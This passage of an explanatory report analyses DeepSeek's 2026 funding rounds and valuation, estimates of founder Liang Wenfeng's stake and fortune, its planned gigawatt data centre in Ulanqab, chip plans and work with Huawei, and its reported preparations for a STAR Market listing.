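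Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic much lower than DeepSeek relative to their sales. In June, *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round*, an AFP report in Oman Observer, gave valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI, set in March, and $965 billion for Anthropic, which has since gone public. At 91 times revenue, they would have annual revenue of only $9.4 billion and $10.6 billion, and both had passed those levels by early 2026.

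DeepSeek looks less expensive relative to OpenAI's total value. In a 2025 article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Forbes reported that analysts and venture capitalists thought DeepSeek could be worth 5 to 10 percent of OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion. After the second round, DeepSeek was worth about 11 percent of OpenAI's March valuation. Much of the increase in DeepSeek's valuation since 2025 therefore reflects higher valuations for AI companies generally.

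### The case for the price

The main argument for the price is revenue growth. Three people told The Information in July that strong growth was helping DeepSeek raise the second round and plan a listing. By Sacra's estimates, annualised revenue rose more than 80-fold in the first nine months of 2026. If it grew another four and a half times, the valuation would fall to 20 times revenue at the same share price. The new investors probably can't sell before 2029, so DeepSeek has about three years to reach that revenue.

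DeepSeek's prices are low, but it apparently does not sell at a loss. Sacra puts its gross margin on API sales at 82.9 percent for January to July, so running the models for these customers cost about 17 percent of what they paid. The margin on all model sales was lower, though above 50 percent by July. The company loses money because of its other costs, including research and staff, which need not grow as fast as sales.

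Usage also kept growing after the price increase. DeepSeek reported 1.54 million daily users of Harness, its application for running AI agents, on 4 November, up from about 271,000 at the end of September, according to Sacra. Harness is free and open source, but DeepSeek charges for the computing that agents use, which is far more than chatbots use.

Some investors may value DeepSeek for reasons other than its profits. In July, Jiang wrote that they were scrambling to back a "national AI champion". Sacra argues that DeepSeek's software could become the standard for running models on Chinese chips, which would help the chip makers among the investors even if DeepSeek earned little from it. Zhihu's chief executive, Zhou Yuan, has defended his company's investment by pointing to its long-term value.

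### The case against it

DeepSeek's growth may not last, because anyone can run its open models on their own machines without paying DeepSeek. Hosting companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI also offer the models to customers who do not want to send data to DeepSeek. Sacra notes that this makes the models more widely used but reduces what DeepSeek earns from them. The problem is unlikely to go away, because Liang has promised investors that he will keep developing open models (Fortune, 2026).

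DeepSeek also has strong competitors in China. Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba offer open models for the same kinds of work, which limits how far DeepSeek can raise its prices. ByteDance's Doubao has overtaken DeepSeek's chatbot as the most used in China. ByteDance also includes DeepSeek's V4 in a coding subscription with its own models and those of other rivals, so the customer pays ByteDance and can easily switch to another model. Tencent owns a stake in DeepSeek but could still favour its own Hunyuan models in WeChat.

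DeepSeek also faces risks abroad. American export controls could make computing more expensive, and Italy and South Korea have blocked or paused its app. Sacra also cites an unconfirmed report by The Information in October that DeepSeek had used outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop a version of V4.1-Flash. If the report is true, DeepSeek could face legal disputes and lose access to such outputs.

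The investors' weak rights are a further reason to think the price is high. Shares without votes are normally worth less than shares with them, but first-round investors who gave up their votes, and the freedom to sell for five years, seem to have received no discount. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has votes, paid about 980 million yuan for its 0.28 percent, according to 郑. That implies a valuation of about 350 billion yuan, the same as the one in Korrun's filing for investors without votes.

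Some potential investors turned the deal down after estimating their return. Faisal adds that the American S&P 500 index had just fallen at least 10 percent from its peak as investors questioned the valuations of AI companies. A planned stock market listing would show whether the public accepts DeepSeek's valuation.

DeepSeek's revenue would have to grow very fast for several more years to justify its valuation of 605.5 billion yuan. Revenue growth so far makes that possible, but most of it came within a few months, and some came from a price increase that DeepSeek can't repeat every year.

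### How Liang's stake comes to 67 percent

金融界 cites an estimate that Liang owns 67.42 percent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. This figure comes from the company's registered capital. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Propels Founder Toward Ranks of World’s Richest* (2025) put his stake at 84 percent, and later reports put it at 84.3 percent, or 8.43 million yuan of the original 10 million. He added 5 million yuan in April 2026, which raised his share of the capital to 13.43 million.

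Dividing 13.43 million yuan by DeepSeek's total registered capital at each stage gives his stake:

| Stage | Total registered capital (yuan) | Liang's stake |
|---|---|---|
| After his April increase | 15,000,000 | 89.5% |
| After the first round | 16,447,496 | 81.65% |
| After the second round | 19,918,707 | 67.42% |

The last two results match the stakes that Коммерсантъ and Faisal report, 81.65 percent before the second round and 67.4 percent after it. The first result matches the Financial Times' figure of 89.5 percent in April. The 89.5 percent therefore seems to be the share Liang owned after the increase, not just the share he controlled, while 84.3 percent was the share he owned before it.

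The estimate assumes that Liang bought no shares in the second round, and that the 20 billion yuan he invested in the first round gave him no shares beyond those he acquired in April. It also leaves out staff options, which would reduce his percentage stake when employees exercised them.

Liang's 67.42 percent of DeepSeek is worth about 408 billion yuan, or $61 billion, at the post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan. His stake was worth the same at the pre-money valuation of 500 billion, when he held 81.65 percent. Selling new shares reduced his percentage but did not make him poorer, because the sale added 105.5 billion yuan to the company's cash. He gained from the higher share price, since the same shares had been worth about 286 billion yuan at the first round's price.

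### Why estimates of his fortune differ

Before DeepSeek had outside investors, nobody could value Liang's shares with any confidence. In February 2025, seven startup founders and AI experts gave Bloomberg estimates of DeepSeek's value ranging from about $1 billion to more than $150 billion. The two rounds narrowed the range, but the 2026 estimates of his wealth still differ by $19 billion.

| Estimate | Liang's fortune | Value of DeepSeek behind it |
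|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, July | $36 billion | about $50 billion |
| Forbes, 2026 | $39.5 billion | probably the first round's |
| Hurun, October | $41.7 billion | probably the first round's |
| Bloomberg, November | $55 billion | $86 billion |

All four are below $61 billion, the value of Liang's DeepSeek shares alone at the second round's price, even though he also owns part of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

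The Hurun Research Institute's list of China's richest people, published on 27 October, put Liang seventh with 280 billion yuan, the highest of 263 newcomers, according to 华尔街见闻's *2026胡润百富榜* (2026). This is close to the 286 billion yuan his shares were worth at the first round's price. Hurun has usually valued fortunes as of about 1 September, before the second round closed. The valuation date therefore explains nearly all of the gap between 280 and 408 billion yuan.

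The $41.7 billion figure comes from *深度求索創始人梁文鋒以417億美元身家首次躋身中國富豪榜前十* (2026), an article by the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社). The article uses a slightly different exchange rate from other outlets. It converts the 670 billion yuan fortune of ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, who tops the list, into $99.7 billion, while Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026) gives $100.5 billion.

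Bloomberg's estimate of Liang's fortune changed with each round. In mid-July it more than doubled, from $16.7 billion to $36 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng overtakes Amodei and Brockman as AI’s richest founder*, links the increase to DeepSeek's new $50 billion valuation.

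3DM's *DeepSeek创始人梁文锋身家约360亿美元 登顶AI模型创作者富豪榜* (2026) gives Liang's stake at that time as about 78 percent. The difference from 81.65 percent may come from the 5 percent option pool that some valuations of the first round included. At 78 percent, his shares would have been worth $39 billion. Bloomberg may have subtracted the roughly $3 billion he had put into the round, or applied a discount because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

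A discount would also explain the November estimate. At Bloomberg's valuation of $86 billion, 67.4 percent of DeepSeek is worth $58 billion, about 5 percent more than Bloomberg's $55 billion estimate of Liang's whole fortune. The other $3 billion of the gap between $55 billion and $61 billion comes from Bloomberg's lower valuation of DeepSeek.

The Forbes figure is the least reliable of the four. The website 0dev, citing a BestBrokers report based on Forbes data, says Liang's fortune rose from $1 billion in 2025 to $39.5 billion in 2026, the fastest percentage growth of any billionaire. But the Forbes article republished by MEXC had already put his fortune at $11.5 billion in 2025, so much of that growth depends on starting from an older estimate. The $39.5 billion is about three quarters of the first round's valuation, which suggests Forbes also used the first round's price with a modest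 discount.

Several headlines call Liang the world's richest creator of AI models. 3DM explains that Bloomberg counts only founders whose main business and revenue come directly from such models. This excludes Zhang, whose company makes Doubao and who is more than twice as rich as Liang on Hurun's list. Liang is far ahead of the other founders who qualify. Faisal puts the fortune of OpenAI's Greg Brockman at $25.5 billion and that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei at $21.6 billion. Their companies are worth about ten times as much as DeepSeek, but the two men own much smaller stakes.

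Liang could not easily turn this fortune into cash. Investors set the price by buying about 17 percent of DeepSeek, and he would probably get much less per share if he tried to sell most of his 67 percent. But a buyer of his whole stake would get control of the company and might pay extra for that.

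## What the money is for: data centres and chips

DeepSeek has published no plan for spending the 105.5 billion yuan. Evidence of its intentions comes from a leaked transcript, press reports and a few company announcements, mostly job adverts and software. In October, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) cited a Shanghai Securities News report that the money was for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring. DeepSeek did not comment.

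### What Liang told investors

Liang spoke with investors for nearly four hours during the first round, and a transcript leaked in July. Yicai obtained a version of more than 34,000 characters and asked DeepSeek to verify it but got no answer, according to Yicai's article of 23 July, which 证券时报 republished as *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*.

The text is probably at least partly genuine. Liang's reported frustration at the online accounts supports this, although a distorted version could have annoyed him just as much. Some of the remarks also match what DeepSeek did later, but a forger could have guessed part of that from public job adverts.

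In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's goal is AGI and that he did not found the company to make as much money as possible. When DeepSeek suddenly gained many users in early 2025, it made little effort to keep them or earn money from them, because he considered such opportunities trivial compared with AGI. He expects the next big advance after agents to be models that keep learning as they work, followed by models that help design their successors and, eventually, by robots.

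Liang also says that DeepSeek's strongest models will probably remain open. He thinks DeepSeek can still charge for them, because few other companies will put in the skill and effort needed to run such models cheaply. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a batch of servers earns back its purchase price in about ten months, which he calls a reasonable profit.

Computing power is the main bottleneck, according to the transcript. Liang says that resources are the only gap between DeepSeek and the United States, and that the company has set some lines of research aside for lack of them. He has not yet seen a point at which making models larger stops improving them, so he says DeepSeek will build its own large computing clusters. This was a statement of intent to investors he was seeking money from, but the company was already hiring staff for the job.

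### The site at Ulanqab

In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing. The jobs were for delivery managers, who get data centres built, and operations engineers, who keep them running, 虎嗅 reported in August. They paid up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026).

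Bloomberg reported on 30 July, citing people familiar with the project, that DeepSeek planned to add one gigawatt of capacity at Ulanqab. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), DeepSeek would build a new facility for part of this capacity and lease the rest from other companies. Two people said it was pushing to have at least some of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. It was unclear which chips the company would use.

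DeepSeek has not publicly announced the project, as The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* notes. But a DeepSeek job advert in July said new staff would help build a gigawatt-scale data centre campus. The advert covered posts in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia, so the campus's link to Ulanqab still depends on Bloomberg's sources, as does the timetable.

The project appears to be at the planning stage. Global Times wrote in October that DeepSeek "is building" the data centre, but it cited earlier reports, and the one from Bloomberg described only a plan. Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab* lists the site as planned and says its exact location is not public. None of these reports mentions a second site.

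DeepSeek may already be using other companies' data centres in Ulanqab. The city's big data bureau lists it alongside Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as a company with a model-training project there, and Huxiu infers that DeepSeek has been renting space and computing power.

Some of the first round's money may also be going into the new project. 人民網's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026), published on 1 September, says that DeepSeek put the June funding into a gigawatt project in a small Inner Mongolian city as soon as the round was raised. If so, the second round is paying for an expansion DeepSeek had already begun to fund.

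### Cold air and a separate power grid

Ulanqab's average temperature is about 4°C, so its data centres need less electricity for cooling. The train from Beijing takes about two hours, which would let engineers from DeepSeek's Beijing office reach the site the same day if something broke. But 虎嗅 points out that the city already had a cold climate and cheap power in 2013, when Huawei became the first company to sign up for a data centre there. For the next ten years, Ulanqab mostly attracted storage and backup facilities.

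虎嗅 argues that the power grid explains the recent boom. State Grid, which the central government owns, runs the network in most of China, including eastern Inner Mongolia, but the regional government owns a separate grid in the west of the region. Wind and solar farms can supply a data centre there over a private line, which avoids grid fees. The regional government loses some of those fees but gains the investment, so it can decide for itself whether to allow such lines.

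Power from such a line can cost as little as 0.28 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against about 0.35 yuan from the grid. A one-gigawatt site running at 80 percent of its capacity would use about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it would save nearly 500 million yuan annually. Over 20 years the saving would be about 10 billion yuan, which is small next to the cost of the chips. There is no report that DeepSeek has signed a contract for a private line.

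DeepSeek could rent data centre space from many companies in the city. The green technology company Envision opened a campus there on 6 August with a planned capacity of two gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The data centre operator GDS signed an agreement with the city in June to invest more than 30 billion yuan over five years in another gigawatt-scale campus. Neither company has a reported deal with DeepSeek.

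### What a gigawatt means

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The industry describes AI data centres by their electrical capacity because it limits how many chips they can run at once.

The research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in the United States first among operating sites in its September 2026 *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*. Colossus 2 has an estimated 0.946 gigawatts of IT power, which covers the computers but not the cooling. DeepSeek's site would be about as large, but it probably won't be the world's largest when it opens, because American companies are working on projects of three and five gigawatts.

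The project would be far larger than anything a single company runs in China today. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that an existing data centre in the same city, possibly used by ByteDance, has 221 megawatts of IT power. Zhipu is also planning a one-gigawatt site, which it wants to fill entirely with Chinese chips.

### How much of a gigawatt the round would buy

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre with the most advanced chips costs about $50 billion, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report.

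The best guide to the cost of data centres with Chinese chips is Epoch AI's estimates for two sites in Inner Mongolia that use Huawei's Ascend processors. Epoch AI expects the VNET site to reach 700 megawatts in 2027 at a total cost of $26.5 billion. For the other site, its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 351 megawatts for $13.3 billion. Both estimates come to about $38 billion per gigawatt, but the match is only weak evidence for that figure because Epoch AI probably used the same cost assumptions for both sites.

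| Chips | Cost of one gigawatt | Second round alone ($15.8 billion) | Both rounds ($23.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $50 billion | 0.32 gigawatts | 0.47 gigawatts |
| Huawei Ascend | $38 billion | 0.42 gigawatts | 0.61 gigawatts |

If DeepSeek spent the whole second round on the site, it would therefore pay for about a third of the planned capacity with Nvidia chips, or two fifths with Chinese ones. That would be enough for a first phase, which fits the reported aim of running at least part of the site by early 2028. To fill the whole gigawatt, DeepSeek would need more money from investors, lenders or customers.

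The cost could be lower. ServerNews notes that AI data centres in China usually cost much less than American ones, so Huang's figure may be too high for Ulanqab. Epoch AI's figures are per gigawatt of IT power, so if DeepSeek's gigawatt includes cooling, the site will hold fewer chips than those figures assume. Leasing would also spread the cost of the buildings over many years of rent. GDS's planned 30 billion yuan is about an eighth of the cost of a full gigawatt of Huawei-based computing, which suggests that most of the expense is in the machines.

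A gigawatt of Huawei chips also does less computing than a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI puts the VNET site's future computing capacity at the equivalent of 388,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. At the same cost per H100 equivalent, the second round would buy about 230,000. High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, each roughly a third as fast as an H100, was equivalent to little more than 3,000 H100s.

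A site this large would be hard to reconcile with Liang's ten-month rule. To earn back $38 billion in ten months, DeepSeek would need about $46 billion a year after running costs, while Sacra put its annualised revenue in September at $1 billion. Even if servers made up only half of the cost, DeepSeek would need about $23 billion a year. It probably plans to use much of the site for training, which brings in no money directly, and to add capacity for paying users as demand grows.

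### Larger models and more staff

An industry analyst told Shanghai Securities News that DeepSeek was believed to be training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027, and some to reach about 10 trillion, but DeepSeek has not announced a model of that size. With the same design and amount of training data, a model four times as large takes about four times as much computing to train.

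Staff will cost far less. In September, DeepSeek advertised about 150 new positions aimed at senior engineers, according to Global Times. If each cost 3 million yuan a year, a generous assumption, the total would be 450 million yuan, less than half a percent of the round.

In the leaked transcript, Liang calls a stable team the one interest that DeepSeek can't give up. Staff received stock options with the first round, which he says greatly reduced the risk of people leaving. Granting options uses no cash, so DeepSeek can compete for researchers without spending much of the new money.

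### Why a company would design its own chip

Training a model is expensive but ends when the model is finished, while inference, or running the model to answer users, costs money with every question. In *DeepSeek moves toward its own AI chip*, Harold calls inference the point at which AI becomes a recurring cost.

Nvidia's processors can handle many kinds of calculation. A chip made only for inference can leave out whatever that task does not need, and its designers can fit the memory and arithmetic to one family of models. CTech's *DeepSeek moves beyond AI models with custom chip project* reports that such chips are generally cheaper and use less power. In *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models*, Chen (2026) quotes an analyst who named lower running costs and a better fit between hardware and software as the main motives for developing such chips.

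Nearly every major AI company is making its own chips or considering it, Axios reported in July in *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026). In June, OpenAI presented its first inference chip, developed with Broadcom.

However, a company has to pay for the design before it has a working chip. Suppose the design costs $2 billion and each finished chip saves $5,000 compared with buying one. The company breaks even only after making 400,000 chips. A small AI company would not need that many, but a gigawatt data centre can hold several hundred thousand. The Ulanqab project therefore makes it easier for DeepSeek to justify designing its own chip.

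### What is known of DeepSeek's chip

Reuters reported on 7 July, citing three people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was developing an inference chip. The project was at an early stage, and one of the three said it had begun about a year earlier. According to CTech's account of the report, DeepSeek had held talks with chip design firms, foundries and memory suppliers. The company declined to comment.

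The hiring is the best-supported detail. Reuters' sources said DeepSeek was expanding its chip team without advertising the jobs, and two people told the South China Morning Post the same. Neither report gives the size of the team.

It is less certain who would make the chip. The Next Web's *DeepSeek is reportedly designing its own AI chip to sidestep US curbs* cites Reuters as saying that SMIC would, but CTech's fuller account and TrendForce's *China AI Model Developers Ramp Up In-house Chips* name no foundry. SMIC is still the most likely choice, because American restrictions keep Chinese designers out of the most advanced foreign foundries. A fund linked to SMIC also owns part of DeepSeek.

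No launch date has emerged for DeepSeek's chip. TrendForce, citing The Information, reports that Zhipu's similar project could take more than two years. If DeepSeek needs that long from the early stage Reuters described, its chip will arrive after the first part of the Ulanqab site is due to open, and DeepSeek will have to fill that part with other companies' chips.

Liang sounds less committed in the leaked transcript. He says whether DeepSeek makes chips depends on how much it would gain, and that he would rather buy them at a reasonable price. If Reuters' source is right about the start date, the project had been running for most of a year when he said this. He may see the project as a fallback that also helps DeepSeek bargain with its suppliers.

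### Programming tools for Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's work with Huawei is further along than its own chip. In April, Huawei adapted its whole range of Ascend "SuperNode" systems to run V4, the South China Morning Post reported on the day of the model's release. These systems link many chips so that they work as one computer. Huawei also said that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training.

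On 30 September, DeepSeek announced on its official WeChat account that it was open-sourcing programming tools for Ascend chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). La República's *DeepSeek se alía con Huawei para desarrollar herramientas de programación de chips* (2026) adds that Huawei supported the work and that the two companies also developed a supernode system together. Anyone can already download the tools for free, but the data centre and the inference chip do not yet exist.

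The new tools address one of Nvidia's main advantages. Most AI developers write programs for its chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, so moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting code. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the tools include TileLang, a programming language that is an alternative to CUDA. A programmer describes a calculation as operations on blocks of data, or tiles, and the software turns this into instructions for the chip.

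Liang had predicted in the transcript that the software for Chinese chips would be fully usable within a year. The release is a step in that direction, but training DeepSeek's largest models on Ascend chips would be a harder test. The Next Web reports that training runs for an earlier model, R2, failed on Huawei hardware and that DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips.

*Deepseek and Huawei partner to develop AI software* (Rao, 2026) describes the partnership as part of a wider Chinese effort to depend less on American chipmakers. The partnership also makes DeepSeek more dependent on Huawei, though DeepSeek's own inference chip would reduce that dependence.

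### Export controls and Nvidia's Blackwell chips

American export controls prohibit the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies, including Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100. In January 2026 the United States began to allow exports of some other powerful chips case by case, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. China's government has asked AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary.

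Blackwell chips therefore have no official price in China. Buyers there would have to pay whatever unauthorised sellers asked, so Huang's $50 billion is a benchmark rather than a price DeepSeek could expect to pay. The Information gave the rising cost of Nvidia's high-end chips as one reason for the larger round.

American officials believe DeepSeek has already evaded the controls by using Blackwell chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews. The allegation concerns existing computers, not the planned site. The Next Web reports that Washington has also considered putting DeepSeek on its Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it.

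### Too few Chinese chips

Huawei supplies roughly half of China's AI chip market, which CTech puts at about $50 billion. But SMIC has made Huawei's Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes the process's yields (the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work) as poor.

SMIC has a newer process that can produce phone chips, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judges it unsuitable for AI chips because they are much larger. Larger chips are more likely to contain a fatal defect. In a simple model where defects fall at random and average one for every two square centimetres of wafer, about 61 percent of chips measuring one square centimetre have no fatal defects, compared with only 5 percent of chips measuring six square centimetres. Manufacturers can save some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts, but large chips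 remain much harder to make.

Memory is the other bottleneck, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Export controls limit China's access to this memory. The links between DeepSeek's shareholders and the memory maker CXMT could help, though no supply agreement has emerged.

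Designing its own inference chip would not solve these problems for DeepSeek. A chip made by SMIC would compete with other Chinese chips for the same production lines and would probably need the same scarce memory. Huawei is building its own factories, which SemiAnalysis expects will free up capacity at SMIC for other customers. Until then, DeepSeek can use its money to secure a larger share of China's chips, which will leave fewer for its rivals.

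## Preparations for a stock market listing

DeepSeek has not announced a plan to go public, and there is no known official record of one. But since July 2026, unnamed sources have told several news outlets that it is preparing an IPO on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It reportedly aims to apply around the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. The application date looks too early, but trading in 2027 is possible.

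### The reported plan

Bloomberg reported on 14 July that DeepSeek had begun preparing an IPO. DeepSeek was working with an accounting firm to finish its financial statements by the end of December and planned to apply then or in early 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO* (2026). The Information reported the same day that DeepSeek might list in Shanghai in 2027. The application date depended on when the accounts were ready, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*.

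On 9 September, two people told Reuters that DeepSeek had hired the broker CITIC Securities to prepare the listing and aimed to begin the IPO process that year. The company had not decided when to sell shares, how many to sell or at what price. The Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald confirmed the hiring through its own sources and learned that CITIC had started due diligence (checking the company's finances and legal affairs) but had not signed a formal agreement to prepare DeepSeek for listing, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026). Another Chinese newspaper, National Business Daily, also confirmed the hiring through its own sources, 郑 reported in November.

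Some later articles made the timetable sound firmer than it was. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) paraphrased the Reuters story as saying that DeepSeek was expected to apply in 2026. In November, 刘 cited market talk of a prospectus by the end of the year. But a Chinese company can begin the IPO process months before it applies, so Reuters' sources may have been describing only the first step.

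### The chief financial officer

DeepSeek's hiring of Yan Wentao (严文韬) as its first chief financial officer is the clearest public sign of preparation. In mid-September, two people told Reuters about the planned appointment, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). 财经网's *严文韬入职DeepSeek任CFO* (2026) reported that he had started work by 23 September.

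Yan, born in 1991, was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. He had previously worked for Tencent's investment department and the fund H Capital. His past deals include ByteDance and two of DeepSeek's competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax.

Yan has never been a finance officer, according to a column on DoNews. DeepSeek's job advert had asked for an expert in accounting standards and tax, preferably a certified accountant. According to the column, Yan's duties include closing the second round and preparing the listing, and his experience fits the first task better. DeepSeek will need other people to build the accounting controls that a listed company must have.

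The appointment of a chief financial officer is limited evidence that DeepSeek is preparing an IPO, because a company raising 105.5 billion yuan would need one even if it planned to stay private. DeepSeek had also been advertising the post since February 2025, more than a year before it took any outside money.

### Why Liang may have changed his mind

Liang used to say that he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not his aim, according to 刘. Applying within a year of the first outside investment is hard to reconcile with being in no hurry, but listing may still not be his aim if he sees it as a way to pay for research.

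Another Reuters source said in September that Liang hoped the IPO proceeds would help him offer stronger incentives to key staff. The listing itself would also help, because employees could eventually sell their shares on the market.

The need for cash has probably become less urgent since then, because the second round raised more than twice its original target. That allows Liang to wait for a better market. STAR Market rules also let companies raise money from existing shareholders while the exchange reviews their applications, according to China Daily's *Capital mkt reforms to pick up pace* (2026).

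Hong Kong would have been the obvious alternative, since Zhipu and MiniMax listed there in early 2026 and Moonshot has filed confidentially to do the same. But Fortune (2026) notes that Chinese regulators in practice treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, which can make approval difficult for companies in strategic technologies.

### The steps of a STAR Market listing

A company has to complete a period of "tutoring" before it can apply to list. Its broker teaches the directors and managers the duties of a listed company and registers the process with the local office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). The registration is public, and when the server maker xFusion hired CITIC for the same purpose, the agreement appeared on the CSRC's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI server leader xFusion hires investment bank* (2026).

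| Step | What happens | DeepSeek in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Broker and accountants examine the company, which becomes a joint-stock company | Due diligence began by September |
| Tutoring | Broker trains the managers, normally for at least three months | No known registration |
| Application | Company submits its prospectus and audited accounts | No known application |
| Review | Exchange asks questions and its listing committee votes | Not started |
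| Registration | CSRC approves the share sale; approval lasts a year | Not started |
| Listing | Company sells shares and trading begins | Reported target of 2027 |

DeepSeek had very likely not registered for pre-listing tutoring by 19 November, when 杨 still said the company planned to start the listing process before the end of the year. A registration would also have been major business news.

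In that case, DeepSeek can hardly apply by the end of December. Even if it registered on 1 December, three months of tutoring would last until March. The CSRC could shorten this period for a company it favours, but xFusion signed its agreement on 31 December and its tutoring was due to last until April or May.

DeepSeek also has to change its legal form, because only a joint-stock company can list and registry extracts from November still show it as a limited liability company (有限公司). The conversion is routine, and the regulator counts the required three years in business from the company's original founding. DeepSeek reached three years in July 2026, the same month Bloomberg reported the preparations.

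### Whether a loss-making company can list

The STAR Market does not require a profit. It has several alternative listing standards, and DeepSeek could use either of two.

Under the fifth standard, companies with little or no revenue can qualify based on expected market value and research progress. In June, CSRC chairman Wu Qing said the regulator would extend the standard to AI, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). A model developer needs an expected market value of about $591 million (4 billion yuan) and at least one large model in operation at scale, according to gentic.news' *Shanghai Exchange Opens IPO Door for Unprofitable AI Labs*, an AI-generated summary of a South China Morning Post article. DeepSeek's second-round valuation is about 150 times that minimum.

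The fourth standard requires an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last financial year. DeepSeek's revenue was roughly 50 million yuan in 2025 but about 475 million in the first seven months of 2026. It should therefore meet the standard once its full-year 2026 accounts are audited, which can't happen before early 2027.

If DeepSeek applied in December, it would have to use the fifth standard, because 2025 would be the last full year in its accounts. It could qualify through its sales by waiting until spring. The difference may matter to the regulator, which promised in late November to keep companies without real results from listing.

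Other requirements could cause DeepSeek more trouble than its losses. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer and used its computers, but it would have to show that it is independent of its controlling shareholder's other businesses. STAR Market companies must also have had a stable core of technical staff for the previous two years, so the exchange will probably ask about the researchers who left. It could also ask where DeepSeek's chips came from, which is a sensitive question because of the American allegations about Blackwell chips. Companies can apply to leave commercial or state secrets out of a prospectus.

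### Votes and the number of shareholders

The STAR Market allows founders of companies with an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan to hold shares with up to ten votes each. The company must create these shares before it lists.

Liang does not need them to keep a majority of the votes. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10 percent of the enlarged company, the usual minimum for an issuer with a large share capital, his stake would fall from about 67 percent to about 61 percent. Through Hangzhou Chengce, he would also cast the votes of the two investor partnerships, which would hold another 22 percent, though he would lose those votes as the partnerships sold their shares to the public.

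The partnerships raise a different problem because an unlisted Chinese company may not issue shares to more than 200 holders in total. If a partnership was set up only to hold shares, the regulator counts each of its partners as a holder. A registered investment fund or qualifying staff shareholding plan usually counts as one holder.

DeepSeek should be well below the limit. Hangzhou Chengyan has 32 partners, and the press has named fewer than a dozen outside investors in the first round. The total could grow if the regulator also counted the investors behind funds that hold only DeepSeek shares. The Monolith fund is one of these, and its backers include 13 listed companies, according to 杨.

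Applicants must also disclose recent shareholders in detail and confirm that nobody holds shares secretly for someone else. DeepSeek's strict checks on the people behind each fund would make this much easier. Liang may have had a listing in mind when he imposed the checks in the first round, but he could just as well have wanted to know who his investors were.

Investors in the first round would probably lose their privileged access to financial information, because a listed company must inform all its shareholders at the same time.

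### When shareholders could sell

The 36-month rule for recent shareholders would keep the second round's investors from selling before late 2029, but the partnership structure could make them wait several months longer. A controlling shareholder can't sell for 36 months after the listing, including shares held indirectly. Companies normally apply the same limit to partnerships that the controlling shareholder manages. Because Liang manages Hangzhou Chengyan through Hangzhou Chengce, a listing in mid-2027 would probably lock Hangzhou Chengyan's shares until mid-2030.

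Liang faces a stricter rule if DeepSeek is still losing money when it lists. He could not sell shares until the company made a profit or three full financial years had passed, which for a 2027 listing means the end of 2030. In the following two years he could sell at most 2 percent of the company's shares each year, unless it had become profitable.

### CITIC Securities as adviser and shareholder

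CITIC Securities has a financial interest in DeepSeek's value as well as in its own fees, because its subsidiary invested 8 billion yuan for an indirect stake of about 1.3 percent.

If CITIC earned a 1 percent fee on a 67 billion yuan offering, it would receive 670 million yuan. A 10 percent rise in DeepSeek's shares would be worth more to CITIC, about 800 million yuan. An adviser in that position has a reason to overlook problems and set a high price.

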